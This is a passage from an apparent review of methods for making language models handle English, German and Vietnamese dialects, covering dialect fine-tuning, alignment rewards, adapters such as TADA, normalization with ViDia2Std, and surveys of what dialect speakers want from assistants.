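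These results show that a model can lose general ability when it trains on a small corpus, and that this loss can outweigh what it learns about dialects. Dialect text may still be useful for classification, since the corpus tested here is small, mostly formal, and contains varieties other than African American English.

#### Alignment and dialect replies

Painter and colleagues report that alignment barely changes benchmark scores but visibly changes what a model writes. The first claim holds for GLUE and VALUE in the table, but there were large exceptions elsewhere. On a set of hard reasoning problems, one alignment method raised Qwen's score from 53.7 to 74.2, and another lowered Llama's from 45.6 to 30.7.

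To encourage dialect, two of the three methods rewarded each answer according to a formula:

reward = 0.8 × dialect features + 0.1 × meaning score 1 + 0.1 × meaning score 2

A classifier estimated how many known dialect features the answer contained, and two other programs compared the answer's meaning with a reference answer's. Two people familiar with each variety then judged pairs of replies from the Llama models. The figures are the percentage of choices, excluding ties, that favored the first model named.

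| Comparison: which reply is more dialectal? | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on dialect answers, against standard answers | 48 | 84 | 87 |
| Aligned to one variety, against aligned broadly | 34 | 71 | 85 |
| Aligned to one variety, against dialect fine-tuning alone | 46 | 55 | 38 |

The last row is the fairest test of alignment, because both models had the same fine-tuning. It shows no consistent effect, and the judges called a tie in 18 to 28 of 50 cases. In the row above it, one model had been trained on dialect answers before alignment and the other on standard ones, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to alignment alone. Painter and colleagues found that fine-tuning introduced most of the dialect features and that alignment only redistributed them.

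GRPO was the alignment method that scored highest for dialect features, but it received the fewest votes when the judges compared all three methods. Some of the features occur in many varieties, so an answer can contain plenty of them and still not sound Indian or Australian. One model trained for Indian English wrote "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". A classifier can easily count that verb form, but a reply full of such forms may not resemble the English that anyone uses.

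### Adapters trained on paired sentences

An adapter is a small set of extra layers that developers insert into a finished model and train while the rest of the model stays fixed. *TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) introduced an adapter that works with many tasks. A developer trains it once for a dialect, then combines it with classifiers trained on standard English.

They took 1,000 standard sentences and converted them to a dialect with Multi-VALUE. The adapter then learned to bring the model's representation of each dialect sentence close to that of its standard version, by minimizing the distance

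‖**h**(standard) − **h**(dialect)‖

A second network learned to distinguish the two representations, while the adapter learned to make them hard to distinguish. Reducing the distance between the representations accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Without the second network, the average score on African American English dropped only from 77.5 to 77.2.

The table gives averages over seven GLUE tasks that Multi-VALUE rewrote. The last column leaves out CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

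| Variety | Without adapter | With adapter | Gain | Gain without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 74.7 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Indian English | 74.4 | 74.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 | 76.7 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Singaporean English | 70.9 | 74.8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

CoLA accounts for most of both large gains. In this task, models judge whether a sentence is acceptable, which is an odd thing to judge once a program has rewritten the sentence with dialect grammar. Developers can also learn little from it about sorting texts by topic or sentiment. The adapter gained about a point at most on the other six tasks. Making representations more similar was evidently not enough for a large improvement here, which is another reason for caution about using similarity to explain the effect of character noise.

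The score on standard English stayed at 83.5, presumably because a developer can leave the adapter out for standard text. That requires identifying which text is in dialect, and dialect identifiers make many mistakes. Held and colleagues used the same program to make the training pairs and the test, and they say they are unsure how the adapter would perform on natural dialect. Training on dialect versions of each task's examples worked better, averaging 80.8 on African American English, but it requires new training for every task.

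*DADA* (2023) trained nearly 200 adapters, each for one grammatical feature, and combined them to cover five English dialects. In *Predicting the Target Word of Game-playing Conversations using a Low-Rank Dialect Adapter*, Srirag, Joshi and Eisenstein (2024) extended dialect adapters from encoder models to decoder models. In *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, Alali and Issam (2026) used LoRA to train a model on Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic, with both unpaired dialect text and translations from English. Merging adapters helped the model write more recognizable dialect without losing the meaning.

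### Converting dialect to the standard first

Developers can also keep the classifier unchanged and convert its input into the standard variety, a method called dialect normalization. For example, the dialectal Vietnamese sentence *Gấy tau nỏ biết mi mô* means "My wife doesn't know you", but Gemini 2.5 Flash translated it as "I don't know where you are". The model translated it correctly after it was converted to Standard Vietnamese.

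In *ViDia2Std*, Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026) built a collection of 13,657 pairs of dialect and standard Vietnamese sentences. They gathered Facebook comments from all 63 provinces that Vietnam had at the time, and nine native speakers cleaned up the dialect sentences and wrote a standard version of each. Ta and colleagues trained several models to convert dialect into standard Vietnamese, then ran an existing sentiment classifier on 1,603 test sentences before and after conversion.

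Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 62.1% after conversion. The classifier corrected 265 errors and made 80 new ones. Most of the improvement was on negative comments, which it had often classified as positive or neutral. It did slightly worse on positive comments, with 12 corrections and 28 new errors.

The gain is large, but the test has several weaknesses:

- Two chatbots supplied the "correct" sentiment labels. In a translation test on similar sentences, the same chatbots gave acceptable translations for only 54.5% and 61.8% of the dialect sentences, so they may have misread some of the comments they labelled.
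- The published figures imply that about 59% of the comments were negative. A program that always answered "negative" would therefore have beaten the classifier before conversion and come close to it afterwards. Macro F1, which such a program would do badly on, rose from 0.48 to 0.58.
- Ta and colleagues had already removed emojis, expanded abbreviations and corrected typing errors in the dialect text. A converter would face messier text on a real website.

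They also tested six translation systems on 600 sentences. Normalization raised the share of acceptable translations into English for all six, by 5.2 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 12.8 for Kimi K2. Gemini had the highest score before normalization and gained the least. A stronger model benefits less from normalization, and any error in that step can still cause a mistranslation.

#### What conversion can remove

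Normalization can erase part of what a writer meant. Ta and colleagues found that their models sometimes replaced formal or specialized terms with common ones and lost the tone of the original. They checked 252 cases in which normalization had made an acceptable translation unacceptable, and attributed 44 of them to the normalization model changing the meaning. In a hate speech filter, the same kind of mistake could turn a local insult into a harmless standard word.

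Tran and colleagues object that a good result after normalization does not show that the model itself can handle dialect. This objection matters to researchers measuring a model's abilities, but less to a company that only needs its classifier to work, provided it tests the converter and classifier together.

Conversion can also affect speakers' sense of identity. In the survey by Blaschke and colleagues, 59% of German dialect speakers opposed a spelling or grammar checker for their dialect, and some said it would bother them if software changed their words to an arbitrary standard form. But 52% wanted translation from their dialect into Standard German, and 61% wanted software that turns spoken dialect into written Standard German. Many speakers apparently accept conversion when they ask for it. A classifier that converts a private copy of a message and leaves the original unchanged avoids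 most of this objection, though the conversion can still lose meaning.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares one example of each approach. The DiaLLM row covers training on dialect text followed by fine-tuning on standard answers.

| Method | Dialect data | Change on dialect text | Change on standard text | Varieties tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise (Srivastava and Chiang) | None | +4.3 points on average with Llama-2 | +0.8 points | 22, related to German, Italian or Arabic |
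| Dialect text (Painter and colleagues) | 20 million tokens | −9.1 to +9.5 points on VALUE | −3.6 to −12.0 points on GLUE | African American, Australian, British and Indian English |
| Adapter (Held and colleagues) | 1,000 sentence pairs, made by a program | +0.3 to +3.9 points | None | 4 kinds of English, made by a program |
| Normalization (Ta and colleagues) | 10,870 sentence pairs for training | +11.5 points on sentiment | Not reported | Vietnamese from 63 provinces |

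The gains are not directly comparable because the studies did not use a common test. A sentiment classifier that starts at 50.6% also has far more room to improve than a model that already scores 75.

Character noise is the most sensible method to try first for a dialect like Bavarian. It needs no dialect data, has been tested most widely on text written by real people, and did little harm to performance on the standard variety. It is a poorer choice for a dialect that differs mainly in vocabulary. Random misspelling will not turn *Kartoffel* into *Grumbier*, the Saarbrücken word for potato, but a converter could learn the connection from a few sentence pairs. Rebuilt corpora such as FineWeb2 may supply unlabelled text for more dialects, though the DiaLLM results suggest mixing in enough standard text to preserve what the model has already learned.

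Developers could also combine the methods, for example by training on character noise and then converting the words that still cause errors. They need some labelled dialect text to test any method, because otherwise they could not tell whether it had produced a gain, like the ten points on German requests, or a loss, like Gemma's.

### What dialect speakers want

Dialect speakers in the German survey were more interested in software that understands dialect, which these training methods aim to improve, than in software that produces it. For virtual assistants, 71% thought one that understands their dialect would be useful, while 48% wanted one that answers in dialect. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Some respondents worried that software would not reproduce their own dialect accurately.

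Many respondents were enthusiasts, but excluding those active in dialect preservation barely changed the order of preferences. Preferences varied more by region. Among the Swiss respondents, 87% wanted assistants that understand dialect. Speakers of Low German, which has several proposed spelling systems, were more in favour of spellcheckers than other respondents in Germany and Austria. Blaschke and colleagues also cite a survey of 37 speakers of creole languages, in which people fluent in the local prestige language were less interested in technology for creoles.

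In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a language model should use African American English. They tended to prefer mainstream English in formal settings like work emails, and were more open to African American English in casual ones like text messages. Many wanted to choose for themselves. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated African American English from models given examples and instructions about as authentic as transcripts of real speech, so quality was not the main obstacle.

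Speakers may also want an assistant to sound different from themselves. In *DialectLLM* (2026), speakers of six kinds of English, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian, compared replies in a user's style with replies in an assistant's style. They preferred the assistant's style in about 81% of cases and the user's in about 4%. Their comments suggest that some dialect features seem natural from a person but out of place in a chatbot's answer.

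Current assistants seldom let users choose the variety of the reply by default. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten families of open models through the stages that turn them into assistants. When one 7-billion-parameter model replied to requests in African American English, it used features of that variety at less than 1% of their natural rate. The rate rose to 57% when the request asked for a reply in the same variety, so the model had kept much of its ability to use it.

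Kou and colleagues added training examples that rewarded dialect replies to dialect speakers. The model's replies did not change until these examples made up a third of the data, and then it also began using dialect features in replies to people who had written in Standard English. A version of the training that penalized too much dialect as well as too little avoided this problem on a small model. A setting in the app would also work for speakers who want dialect replies, without requiring the software to guess a user's variety from a short message.
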